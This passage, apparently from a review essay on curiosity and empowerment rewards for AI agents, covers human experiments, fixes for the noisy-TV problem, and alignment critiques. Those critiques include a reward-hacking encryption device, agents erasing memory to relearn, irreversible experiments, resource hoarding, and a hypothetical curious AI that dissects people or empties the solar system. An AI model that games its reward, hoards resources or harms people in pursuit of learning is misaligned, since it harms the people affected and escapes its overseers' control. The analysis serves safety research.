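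After people had watched nine results from each machine, the researchers added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked them to make an extra-small star. Among the children, 46% chose the right slot on the second machine, as did 81% of the adults. Both groups could also apply what they had learned to hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness. In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used machines that controlled either size or brightness while the other property varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the one that controlled size.

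These results show that people recognise control and can use it when asked for a particular result. They don't show that people want control for its own sake, because a machine with random results is a poor choice for anyone who has to make a small star. People's choices of which of the first three machines to keep were more relevant. To make new things at work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the controllable, variable machine. For play, 31% and 59% did, and both groups chose the random machine more often than for work. The children's choices for play were spread about evenly over the three machines, so empowerment alone doesn't explain what they wanted. They may have liked the variety, or thought the random machine had a pattern they hadn't found yet.

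In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Dai and Gopnik (2025) measured what people learned as well as what they chose. In their first experiment, 41 adults combined coloured objects for up to ten minutes to find a hidden rule, then answered 12 questions about new combinations. In the second, 40 adults built objects from features such as colour and shape to find out which features activated a detector. The right features activated it 80% of the time, and the wrong ones 20%.

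The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1.49 means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by 1.49, and a ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Measure | Choices, first experiment | Correct answers, first | Choices, second experiment | Correct answers, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1.12 | no reliable effect | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Empowerment | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 2.10 |
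| Entropy | 1.10 | no reliable effect | 0.87 | no reliable effect |

Dai and Gopnik's experiments are the best human evidence that the two drives are distinct. Their measures of information gain and empowerment were only weakly correlated, and each helped to predict choices when the analysis included the other. Information gain predicted correct answers only in the second experiment, where they measured it by the expected change in beliefs. In the first, they measured it by counting how often a person had tried each action. Information gain may therefore have failed to predict correct answers in the first experiment because the count was a poor measure of it.

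Both experiments told people to find a rule and paid a bonus for performance, so people may have sought control in order to learn. The empowerment result is also hard to interpret because the paper's formula scores a set of available actions, while the analysis requires a score for each choice. In the first experiment, adding all three measures improved the prediction of correct answers only marginally (p = 0.084).

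### Knowledge that permits no intervention

Astronomy is a hard case for the claim that causal learning necessarily increases empowerment. Yiu and colleagues discuss the moon, which causes the tides although nobody can move it. They argue that an intervention such as moving the moon need only make sense in theory. The claim that the moon causes the tides means that the tides would change if someone moved the moon.

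This reply keeps causation linked to intervention, but not to empowerment, which depends on what the agent itself can do. If none of a person's actions can move the moon, learning about its pull adds to her knowledge, like the list of digits in the locked room, but gives her no control over the tides. Her empowerment over them stays at 0 bits.

Someone who already understands the tides can still use that knowledge. Suppose a sailor must choose between two channels, one passable only at high water and the other only at low water, and each tide is equally likely. If she doesn't know the tide, her choice has no predictable effect on whether she gets through, so she has 0 bits of empowerment over the result. If she knows it, even just from a tide table, she has 1 bit, because she can choose to get through or run aground. Sailors used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides by gravity,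 so they could gain this control by predicting the tides without having the right theory of what causes them.

Gopnik and her colleagues could instead measure the control an imaginary agent would have if it could set the moon's position. This would link empowerment much more closely to causation, but the measure would describe the moon and the tides rather than the person studying them. A planner rewarded for causal knowledge would study relations that only the imaginary agent could use, but one rewarded for its own empowerment would have no reason to.

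The claim also fails in the other direction. A prisoner who walks out of an unlocked cell gains many options without learning anything new about causes. Yiu and colleagues distinguish learning how the world works from changing it, such as when an engineer connects a pedal to an engine. They acknowledge that existing mathematics of causal models and empowerment doesn't fully capture the connection they propose, and they call for a formal link between the two.

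People sometimes take risks to gain knowledge with no obvious practical use. Gruaz and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. Even this experiment doesn't fully separate curiosity from empowerment, since someone who knows the secret might be able to perform the trick. A better test would have to offer knowledge that nobody can use, such as the composition of a distant star, and require people to give up some control to get it.

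## How noise defeats curiosity, and the repairs

An agent rewarded for prediction error may never stop watching television static, though a person would soon lose interest. Each picture of static is new, so the agent's predictions keep failing and it keeps collecting reward. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. The two *AIXIjs* agents that stopped exploring to watch a noisy tile had a version of it.

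### Why the reward never falls

Let x be the next observation, x̂ the agent's forecast and m the average of all the observations that could come next. The expected squared error has two parts:

E[(x − x̂)²] = E[(x − m)²] + (m − x̂)²

The second part comes from the agent's ignorance and falls to 0 as the forecast approaches m. The first part is irreducible noise, which learning cannot change because it does not contain the forecast. Suppose a screen has 200 pixels, each black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at every step. The best forecast is 0.5 for every pixel, and the squared error still averages 200 × 0.25 = 50. A corridor that the agent has fully learned gives the agent a reward of 0.

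Measuring surprise instead of squared error does not help, because the reward then converges to the entropy of the next observation, as *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) points out. For this screen, that entropy is 200 bits per picture.

### A television in a maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The agents predicted features, short summaries of each image computed by a neural network. Even when that network had random weights, the curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 70% of the Atari games. Noise caused no visible trouble in these games, so the researchers built an environment where it would.

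Burda and colleagues started with a maze of nine rooms and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room farthest from the start. An agent with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The evidence is a set of learning curves, which in this study usually average only three runs.

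*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) introduced features intended to resist noise, and one of the two curious agents in the maze used them. The features come from a network that infers which action the agent took between two successive observations. This task doesn't require representing anything the agent's actions do not influence, so static on a distant screen should drop out of the features. But if the agent holds the remote control, a change of picture reveals that it pressed the button. Including the picture in the features then helps the network infer the action, and the agent earns reward for failing to predict the picture. The repair therefore fails where the agent has some control over the noise.

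Burda and colleagues note that a weak model or a partial view of the surroundings can leave an agent stuck even when the world is not random. A robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, for example, may never learn to predict how each key will move.

### Predicting a fixed target

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced RND, which rewards the agent for one network's error in reproducing the output of another, whose random weights never change:

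r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here f is the fixed network and f̂ the trained one. Each image has exactly one correct output, so the prediction target contains no randomness. The two networks can also have similar designs, so f̂ can in principle match f. The prediction error, which is the reward, should then be high mainly for images unlike those the agent has seen, so the reward measures novelty.

Burda and colleagues tested RND on six Atari games with rare rewards. They used "sticky actions", meaning the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. An agent rewarded for errors in forecasting the next observation averaged 400. It ran into the noisy TV problem, moving back and forth between two rooms because it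 could not tell whether a repeated action near the boundary would carry it across.

RND has no such difficulty with a doorway, since both rooms soon become familiar. Varied static is harder because every picture is new to the trained network. Jarrett and colleagues note that if the noise is diffuse enough, the network may never learn the right outputs.

RND also left a planning problem unsolved. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player must open the last two doors, which means leaving two easier doors shut. A far-sighted learner would save the keys to reach new rooms, but the RND agent had too little incentive to do this and rarely succeeded.

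### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, gave the agent five world models and rewarded it when their forecasts differed. With x̂ᵢ for the forecast of model i and x̄ for the average forecast, the reward is the variance:

r = average over i of ‖x̂ᵢ − x̄‖²

The models start with different random weights and train on different samples of the agent's experience, so their predictions differ for places the agent has seldom visited. In front of static, each model learns to predict the average picture, and the differences disappear. Suppose each of many models is trained on n tosses of a fair coin and predicts the proportion of heads in its sample. The variance among their predictions is 0.25/n on average, which is 0.0025 after 100 tosses, while the mean squared prediction error is still about 0.25.

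Pathak and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s, while the disagreement reward fell almost to zero for both. In the maze, the two rewards did about equally well without the television, and disagreement did better with it.

Disagreement does not depend on the next observation, so an agent can calculate it for an action it has only imagined. This helped a real robot arm learn to handle objects. With new objects, the arm made contact in about 67% of attempts, compared with 17% for random movements. But Pathak and colleagues tested this planning only over short horizons.

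The method works only if the models' predictions differ until the data make them agree. Jarrett and colleagues report that in practice the predictions often converge too early, which removes the reward while there is still something to learn. Training several large models also takes a lot of compute. A version that needed less compute got its different predictions from a single network by randomly switching off parts of it, but it did worse on Atari games with sticky actions.

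### Separating noise from ignorance

Another approach keeps a single model and estimates how much of its error is noise. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a network that produces both a forecast x̂ and a variance σ̂² for each pixel. The reward, averaged over pixels, is

r = (x − x̂)² − ησ̂²

where η sets the weight of the subtraction. In its simplest form, the network's training loss is

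L = (x − x̂)² / (2σ̂²) + ½ log σ̂²

A larger variance reduces the first term and increases the second. The loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. For a fair coin, this error is 0.25, so with η = 1 the average reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

The same calculation shows that the loss does not distinguish errors caused by noise from errors that more training would remove. If the network learns the variance before it learns the forecast, it will treat both kinds of error as noise, and the agent will lose its reward for something it could have learned.

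In the digits test, the subtraction made both kinds of image equally rewarding. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested the subtraction in grid worlds of four and six rooms, where the agent could trigger a noisy television. Only the agent that used the subtraction explored much when the television was present. That agent and one rewarded for plain prediction error explored about equally well when there was no television.

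Jarrett and colleagues instead ask whether an outcome makes sense in hindsight. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but she can explain it once she knows how the die fell. In their method, one network takes what happened as input and produces a summary, z, of the luck involved. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and z, and the agent earns reward for whatever this network fails to reconstruct.

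If z simply copied the outcome, it would explain everything and the agent would never receive a curiosity reward. The method therefore adds a training term that penalizes any dependence of z on the state and the action. If z still contains too little, the agent is rewarded for noise, and if it contains too much, learnable facts are treated as noise. Jarrett and colleagues report state-of-the-art exploration of *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, and no loss of performance when the actions are not sticky.

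### Measuring progress without memorising noise

A simple neural version of learning progress still rewards noise. It trains the model on the latest observation and rewards the fall in error on that same observation. Suppose a model forecasts 0.5 for a fair coin and moves its forecast a tenth of the way toward each result. When heads (1) comes up, the forecast rises to 0.55 and the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the agent receives a reward of 0.0475. Every later toss also produces some reward, although the model is only adjusting to the latest result. Over a history with equal numbers of heads and tails, the same change would have raised the average error from 0.25 to 0.2525. Compression progress avoids this mistake because it compares how well the old and new models describe the whole history.

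Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid it by scoring the model on observations it has not yet trained on. A second network estimates how large the error of the model's previous version would have been, and the reward is

r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

When the agent faces static, the two errors are about equal, so the reward averages 0. For a simplified setting with Gaussian noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of information gain and that the two reach 0 together. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but these results do not establish that, because a larger reward could still come with a smaller gain.

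In the digits test, their reward fell to zero for both kinds of image after about 150 steps. The variance method took about 400 steps and temporarily favoured the random digits. They also compared several rewards in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of the car's possible states that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

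| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt learning progress the least, but the method's lead over disagreement was smaller than the variation between runs, and without noise it was well behind. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, learning progress reached the most places both when one wall showed static (1,434) and when a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it stood idle (1,340). In the maze without noise, a novelty method did slightly better.

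Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, begin with the total improvement in the model's forecasts for everything the agent has seen. For any one observation, the successive improvements add up to the error when the agent saw it minus the error at the end of training, because everything in between cancels. This suggests the reward

r = error now − error at the end of training

The final error is not available in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it from the error that remains after each update. Using plain prediction error amounts to assuming the final error will be 0.

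They tested this on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while the cells in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the model's error on the left half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Error minus critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
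| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √50 = 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned almost nothing about the left half. RND worked when it received the agent's position but failed when it received the random pixels, as expected from the objection about diffuse noise. One-step progress did worse than random moves, which is consistent with it rewarding the agent for memorising noise. The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain, because they reward visits to both halves equally.

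An agent that knew the true noise level reached 1.74, so the critic came close to the best result possible with this kind of reward. But Bhaskara and Wang designed the grid for this purpose and did not compare their method with disagreement, variance estimates or hindsight. Hou and colleagues report smaller margins, but their evidence is stronger because they compared their method with more of the rival repairs and tested it on camera-like images, continuous movement and Atari games. Neither group tested the other's method.

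### Why exact information gain ignores static

An ideal reasoner revises its belief in each possible description θ of the world by Bayes' rule:

p(θ|a,o) = p(θ) × p(o|a,θ) / p(o|a)

If the agent already knows how the static arises, a given picture has the same probability under every θ. The fraction is then 1, so the agent's beliefs don't change and its information gain is 0, however improbable the picture. The noisy TV is a failure case for some approximations of information gain, but not for the exact quantity when the agent knows the noise process. Yiu and colleagues describe it more broadly, as a classic failure of systems that seek information gain.

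If the agent doesn't know the odds, the screen attracts it for a while. Suppose each of the 200 pixels has its own unknown bias, like the coin whose first toss gives about 0.28 bits. The first picture then gives about 56 bits, compared with 1 bit for the lever, and the gain drops below 1 bit per picture only after about 140 pictures. Until then the agent does learn, but only about the odds of static.

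Exact updating is impractical for an agent with a camera, because it would have to assign a probability to every possible description of its world. Mavor-Parker and colleagues say that estimating this kind of uncertainty for complex images is an unsolved problem. A neural network has one set of weights, or at best a rough range of them, and a reward based on how much the weights change can reward changes that aren't learning. When its forecast is 0.5, the model that moves a tenth of the way toward each coin toss shifts by 0.05, however many tosses it has seen. An ideal reasoner that has seen 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, would shift by only 0.0005. Other approximations, such as the one that drew the Dreamer agent to randomly moving walls, measure the wrong beliefs.

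### Empowerment in front of the same screen

Static that the agent cannot influence adds nothing to its empowerment, because the static carries no information about the agent's actions. It can reduce empowerment if it hides effects that the agent would otherwise see.

If the agent has a remote control, its empowerment depends on whether the picture reveals which action it took. Suppose a button replaces the current picture with one drawn at random from a set, and the picture stays the same if the agent does nothing. The agent can then tell from the picture whether it pressed the button, unless the same picture is drawn again. The table gives the empowerment for this remote and for others on which the agent must press one of ten buttons at every step.

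| What the remote does | Empowerment (one step) |
|---|---|
| One button, draws from 2 pictures | 0.32 bits |
| One button, draws from 10 pictures | 0.76 bits |
| One button, draws from a very large set | nearly 1 bit |
| Ten buttons, each with its own fixed picture | 3.32 bits |
| Ten buttons, each drawing from its own separate set | 3.32 bits |
| Ten buttons, all drawing from the same set | 0 |

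If each press shows one of 1,024 pictures at random, it brings 10 bits of surprise but still at most 1 bit of empowerment. An empowerment-seeking agent therefore values the button rather than the randomness. A remote with ten recognisable channels could keep it occupied indefinitely, as the echo command would Cannell's text agent, even if the pictures contained no noise.

These values assume that the agent knows how the remote works. Static stops affecting Massari and colleagues' bonus once both of its networks have learned what they can, because it raises both errors equally and cancels out. Estimates from little experience are less reliable. Suppose two buttons each show a random picture from the same set of 100, so that the agent's true empowerment is 0. After pressing each button once, the agent will almost always have seen two different pictures. Gruaz and colleagues' counting formula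 would then give 0.47 bits, the same as for a junction with two real exits. A few more presses would raise the estimate further, because most pictures would still have appeared for only one button. The estimate would approach 0 only after the agent had seen most of the pictures many times with each button.

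## Failures that remain after noise is handled

An agent that ignores noise perfectly can still spend all its time on things that no person would think worth learning. Schmidhuber gave a talk on compression progress at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, he proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, because they would lead it to do science and create art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that such an AI would instead build devices that encrypt simple streams of 0s and 1s and then reveal the key. The New Atlantis's live report (2009) describes the talk's account of science, art and humour, but not the moral claim or Yudkowsky's reply.

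### A device that encrypts zeros

Suppose the device picks a random key of k bits and uses it to encrypt n zeros. An agent with limited computing power can't distinguish the result from coin tosses, so it stores all n bits. Then the device displays the key. The agent can now replace the stream with a program for the cipher, which takes c bits, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. It has to store the key either way, so its compression progress is

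(n + k) − (k + c + log₂ n) = n − c − log₂ n

The table uses a million zeros, a 256-bit key and a 10,000-bit program. After the first message, the agent has the program and doesn't need to store it again.

| | First message | Each later message |
|---|---|---|
| Bits stored before using the key | 1,000,256 | 1,000,256 |
| Bits stored after using the key | 10,276 | 276 |
| Compression progress | 989,980 | 999,980 |

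This is close to the maximum for any data, because an agent cannot save more bits than it would otherwise have stored, and it saves 99.97% of them on each later message. Real discoveries earn the agent much less over time. Newton's law of gravity shortens its record of every falling apple it has seen, but it then compresses each new apple's record on arrival and earns nothing for it. The device chooses a new key every time, so the agent keeps earning nearly a million bits per message while learning only old keys.

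Filtering out noise doesn't help, because the key, once revealed, explains every bit of the stream. Exact information gain is less vulnerable to the device. An ideal reasoner could test all possible keys against the stream and find the right one before the device revealed it, so it would gain at most 256 bits per message, or nothing if it treated the keys as tosses of a fair coin. A real agent can't test all the keys, because there are 2²⁵⁶ of them.

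Adding empowerment to the reward doesn't fix this either. An agent with 17 actions has at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits of one-step empowerment. If the device needs one step to show the stream and another to show the key, it gives about 500,000 bits of compression progress per step. A designer would have to multiply empowerment by more than 120,000 to match that, and ordinary discoveries would then hardly affect the agent's choices.

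### Computing time and impatience

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) examines a similar thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Rayhawk's agent records 2ⁿ bits from such a generator and then looks up its n-bit seed. With n = 40, the agent replaces about 1.1 trillion bits with 40 bits and a short program. Many ciphers add a pseudorandom sequence to the message, so a device that encrypts zeros with such a cipher prints the sequence itself.

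The seed's value depends on whether the agent counts running time when it measures a description. If it doesn't, the agent can describe the sequence in a few dozen bits without the seed, using a program that tries every seed until one reproduces the beginning of the sequence. Looking up the seed then brings no progress. Schmidhuber has also suggested counting time, with a saving of one bit in length treated as equal to halving the running time. On that measure, Looks calculates that the seed saves at most about log₂ n bits, or 5.3 bits when n = 40.

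Neither calculation helps the agents for which Schmidhuber proposed compression progress. Those agents have limited computing power, and Looks points out that they can't try every seed. A modern computer could run a trillion short trials, but the search soon becomes infeasible as the seed gets longer.

Looks therefore suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. Pseudorandom sequences would get zero weight, while faces and the knowledge in books would count. This makes the principle more practical but less general, because someone has to supply the weights. The weighting may also be easy to get around. *Unforeseen maximum* warns that when a designer rules out one unwanted option, the next best option is often a close variant of it. Here, the device could encrypt simple drawings of faces instead of zeros.

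A second objection in the same paper concerns people rather than machines. A planner that discounts by the same factor at every step never reverses its preference just because time has passed. People and many animals discount in a way that is closer to dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Suppose a quick look at a painting gives 4 units of insight now, and a patient look gives 10 units three steps later. Ten steps beforehand, the quick look is worth 4/11 = 0.36 and the patient one 10/14 = 0.71. When the time comes to choose, they are worth 4 and 2.5, so the viewer switches to the quick look.

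Looks concludes that people prefer experiences that limit how fast they can take in the reward, even if the total is smaller. A film, unlike a painting, imposes such a limit. This is a reasonable correction to the claim that compression progress explains art, though Looks offers no experiment on art to support it. Impatience would not protect an artificial agent from the encryption device, because the device can use short messages and reveal each key immediately.

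### Predicting progress

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber called attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "doomed". He argued that once someone publishes a workable recipe for self-improving AI, users will give their systems many different goals, and competition will determine which of them survive. That may be true, but Schmidhuber has not relied on any particular goal to make AI safe, and his argument doesn't defend compression progress as a goal.

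More recently, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) redefines interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from spending more effort on something. Earlier measures capture progress only after the agent has done the computing, but an agent that chooses its own problems needs an estimate in advance.

The shortest known description of some data can shrink as the agent considers more complex explanations. Under two standard assumptions about which data are likely, the chance of another such breakthrough roughly halves with each bit of complexity added since the last one. After ten bits without progress, it is about 1 in 1,000, apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly affect this chance. Under a third assumption, which favours data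 that programs can produce quickly, the agent should expect almost no further progress.

These results assume running times far beyond any physical computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems. The largest test covered about 2.3 billion programs, each with a limit of 100,000 steps. Here too, the longer it had been since the last breakthrough, the less progress was still to come.

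This gives an agent a sensible rule for abandoning hopeless problems, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky. An encrypted stream looks unpromising until the key arrives, because the agent makes no progress on it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber count new data as most interesting when it reveals a shorter description of what the agent has already stored, and the key does this. They also expect a mature agent to learn what tends to bring progress. After ten messages and ten keys, such an agent would have good reason to expect an eleventh pair, so the new definition would help it find the device and stay there.

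### Facts without end, and a world without new facts

In 1955, the RAND Corporation published a book of a million random digits. Like the list in the locked room, the digits are fixed facts rather than noise, and an agent that reads them all receives 3.32 million bits of information gain. A reward based on disagreement between models also favours reading them, because the models' predictions differ for an unseen page and match once the models have memorised it. The world contains a practically endless supply of such facts, including the position of every grain of sand on a beach.

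The book of digits yields no compression progress if the measure counts the length of the model. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain that a network that only memorises its data adds one bit to the model for every bit it saves elsewhere. They note that information gain usually ignores the size of the model, and that neither measure is a special case of the other. The book therefore attracts an agent that seeks information gain but not one that seeks compression progress, while the encryption device mainly attracts the agent that seeks compression progress.

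An empowerment bonus would not make the agent stop reading the book, because the agent could carry it to wherever it has the most control. The reward for empowerment gain covers only what the agent learns about its own influence, so it would exclude the digits, but also most of astronomy.

In a small enough world, the agent eventually learns everything. Its total expected information gain can't exceed its initial uncertainty, so its reward eventually falls to zero everywhere. An agent with no other drive then has no reason to prefer any action to another, even preserving a library it has memorised to burning it. Schmidhuber adds that a curious agent should predict this decline in reward and plan for it, but that traditional learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to do this optimally.

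Empowerment helps here because it still motivates the agent when there is nothing left to learn, so the agent would keep itself and its tools in working order. But the agent would protect the library only if the books gave it options that its own memory didn't.

### Learning the same thing twice

A reward for improvement can give an agent a reason to get worse first. The agent that found the rule behind the alternating lamp earned 960 bits. If it could delete the rule and discover it again, it might earn another 960.

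If the designer rewards improvements but doesn't penalise losses, the agent gains 960 bits each time it deletes and relearns the rule. Schmidhuber's formula also counts losses, so deleting the rule would bring a reward of −960 and the cycle would add up to zero. The agent can still gain under this formula if it erases the record along with the rule, because no history is left on which it could perform worse. The next thousand flashes then give it another 960 bits. Schmidhuber's instruction to store everything prevents this, provided that the agent can't alter its own memory.

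Information gain has a worse version of the problem. The divergence that defines it is never negative, so a program that applies the formula to any change of belief also rewards forgetting. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a lamp is red and damages its memory until it is only 50% sure. The formula gives 2.33 bits for the damage and another 0.92 bits when the agent becomes 99% sure again. The mathematics of information gain assumes an ideal reasoner that never forgets, so it doesn't cover this case. But neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train on new data, and a familiar place can then become rewarding again even if the agent didn't deliberately damage its memory.

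Adding empowerment gives the agent a reason to remember how its buttons are wired, because forgetting lowers its empowerment. It has no such reason to remember a book of random digits, so it could still read the book, forget it and read it again.

### Experiments that nobody can undo

Curiosity rewards an agent for what an experiment reveals but doesn't penalize it for what the experiment destroys. Suppose a species of bird lives on a single island and a curious agent wants to know whether the species would survive a fire. An agent that plans ahead would wait, because it couldn't learn how the birds sing or nest if the fire killed them. Once it had learned everything else about them, the fire would be the only experiment left, and the agent would start it to gain one bit of information. By contrast, the explorers in Cohen and colleagues' result destroy themselves because they have to keep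 testing every possibility.

Empowerment discourages the fire only to the extent that the birds add to the agent's own options, and it doesn't include their value to anyone else. If the agent can bring about 1,000 distinguishable states and loses one of them with the birds, its empowerment falls from log₂ 1,000 to log₂ 999, a loss of 0.0014 bits per step. If the two rewards are weighted equally, one bit of information outweighs this loss unless the agent expects to continue for about 700 steps or more.

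### Echoes and hoards

Empowerment has its own failures that don't involve noise. Trivial control can satisfy it, as the echo command did for Cannell's text agent, and a mirror can do the same for a robot. A robot with ten joints, each with eight positions, can produce 8¹⁰ different reflections. Over enough steps to reach any posture, this gives it 30 bits of empowerment in an otherwise empty room. Cannell suggested measuring influence on the world instead of on the sensors, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because the robot's body is part of the world. Ji and colleagues counted only the agent's inventory, which requires deciding in advance which kind of control matters.

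Curiosity is a partial remedy because the agent soon learns all it can from an echo. If it is rewarded for the sum of curiosity and empowerment, it will leave for a place that offers equal empowerment and something to learn. If leaving permanently reduces its empowerment, the best choice depends on how many steps it has left. For example, if the agent could learn 29 bits elsewhere but would lose 0.1 bits of empowerment at every later step, it should leave if it has fewer than 290 steps left and stay if it has more.

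Empowerment leads to hoarding because it counts options whether or not the agent uses them. For example, an agent might hold a ticket for one journey to any of seven islands, with no way back and nothing to do on arrival. It can choose among seven journeys and staying put, so it has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. After the journey it has none. If its reward at each step equals its empowerment, keeping the ticket for 100 steps brings 300 bits, while travelling after 50 steps brings only 150. The agent will therefore keep the ticket until the end, even if the islands are beautiful.

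A curious agent would use its ticket to travel to the island with the most to learn. If it were also rewarded for empowerment and had 100 steps left, it would give up the ticket only if it expected to learn more than 300 bits there. So curiosity can make an agent spend what it has saved, but an agent with a long future has more reason to save. This is a problem for other people when the agent hoards money, land or computers that they could have used.

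### A maximally curious AI

Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safeguard when he introduced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). His reason, which Fortune (2023) reported later that year, was that "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity", so an AI that tried to understand the universe would want to keep people around.

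xAI's alignment plan has some appeal. In remarks quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Musk argued that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, and he worried that a system trained to be good might flip into its opposite. Schmidhuber shares some of his optimism. His 2017 interview in The Hindu is headlined *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also give some theoretical support for the idea that people could stay interesting for a long time. They suggest that biological systems offer an almost endless supply of regularities, with each discovery exposing new puzzles.

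Musk has kept the theme but changed the emphasis. AIgazine's *Elon Musk outlines 3 core AI safety principles* lists truth, curiosity and beauty, with curiosity meant to direct an AI toward understanding humanity. TheZvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) concludes that Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. It adds that xAI's former safety team has left and that Musk responded by calling safety everyone's job. This is an opponent's reading of the interview, but if it is right, the argument that curiosity will protect people now matters less to Musk.

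Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered the original plan by observing that scientists are curious about fruit flies and that this usually harms the flies. An AI that found people interesting might make half of them suffer so that it could compare them with the rest. It might also find it more efficient to dissect a few thousand people and simulate the others. And it could lose interest in people once it understood them. Schmidhuber himself predicted such a loss of interest on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, where he said that AIs would be fascinated by life at first, lose interest once they understood it, and then learn most from other AIs.

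The formulas for curiosity are consistent with Alexander's view. Information gain and compression progress both depend on what the agent can learn from people, and neither includes a term for their welfare. Even if people were endlessly interesting, they would have to compete with the encryption device, which offers nearly as many bits of progress as the agent can observe. Alexander also anticipated this kind of problem when he guessed that most formal definitions of curiosity would have some "superstimulus" that people find very boring.

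*Maximal curiousity is not useful*, a forum post, points out that the proposal is ambiguous about whether an AI would seek truth as a means or for its own sake. People usually want the truth because it helps them achieve something else, though a child may love facts about dinosaurs for their own sake. If an AI seeks truth only as a means, whether people are safe depends on its other goals, while an AI that seeks truth for its own sake has all the problems of a curiosity reward.

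Astral Codex Ten also doubts that anyone could train an AI to have the intended kind of curiosity. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but several goals would produce the same behaviour during training. For example, an AI might explore ruins in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could reach that goal more easily by emptying the solar system, which would leave nothing unknown. A reward for having no uncertainty left would favour this, but a reward for information gain wouldn't, because the agent learns very little from atoms it has removed.

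Empowerment would not make such an AI safe, since it might have the most options if it controlled everything that people now use. Cannell's proposal to reward an AI for empowering people would protect them more directly, but it relies on concern for people rather than on curiosity.

Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders than one built to be curious above all. The owner of an obedient AI could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas the curious AI would have no reason to obey. But he also says that researchers can't yet reliably give an AI any goal, which would include obedience.
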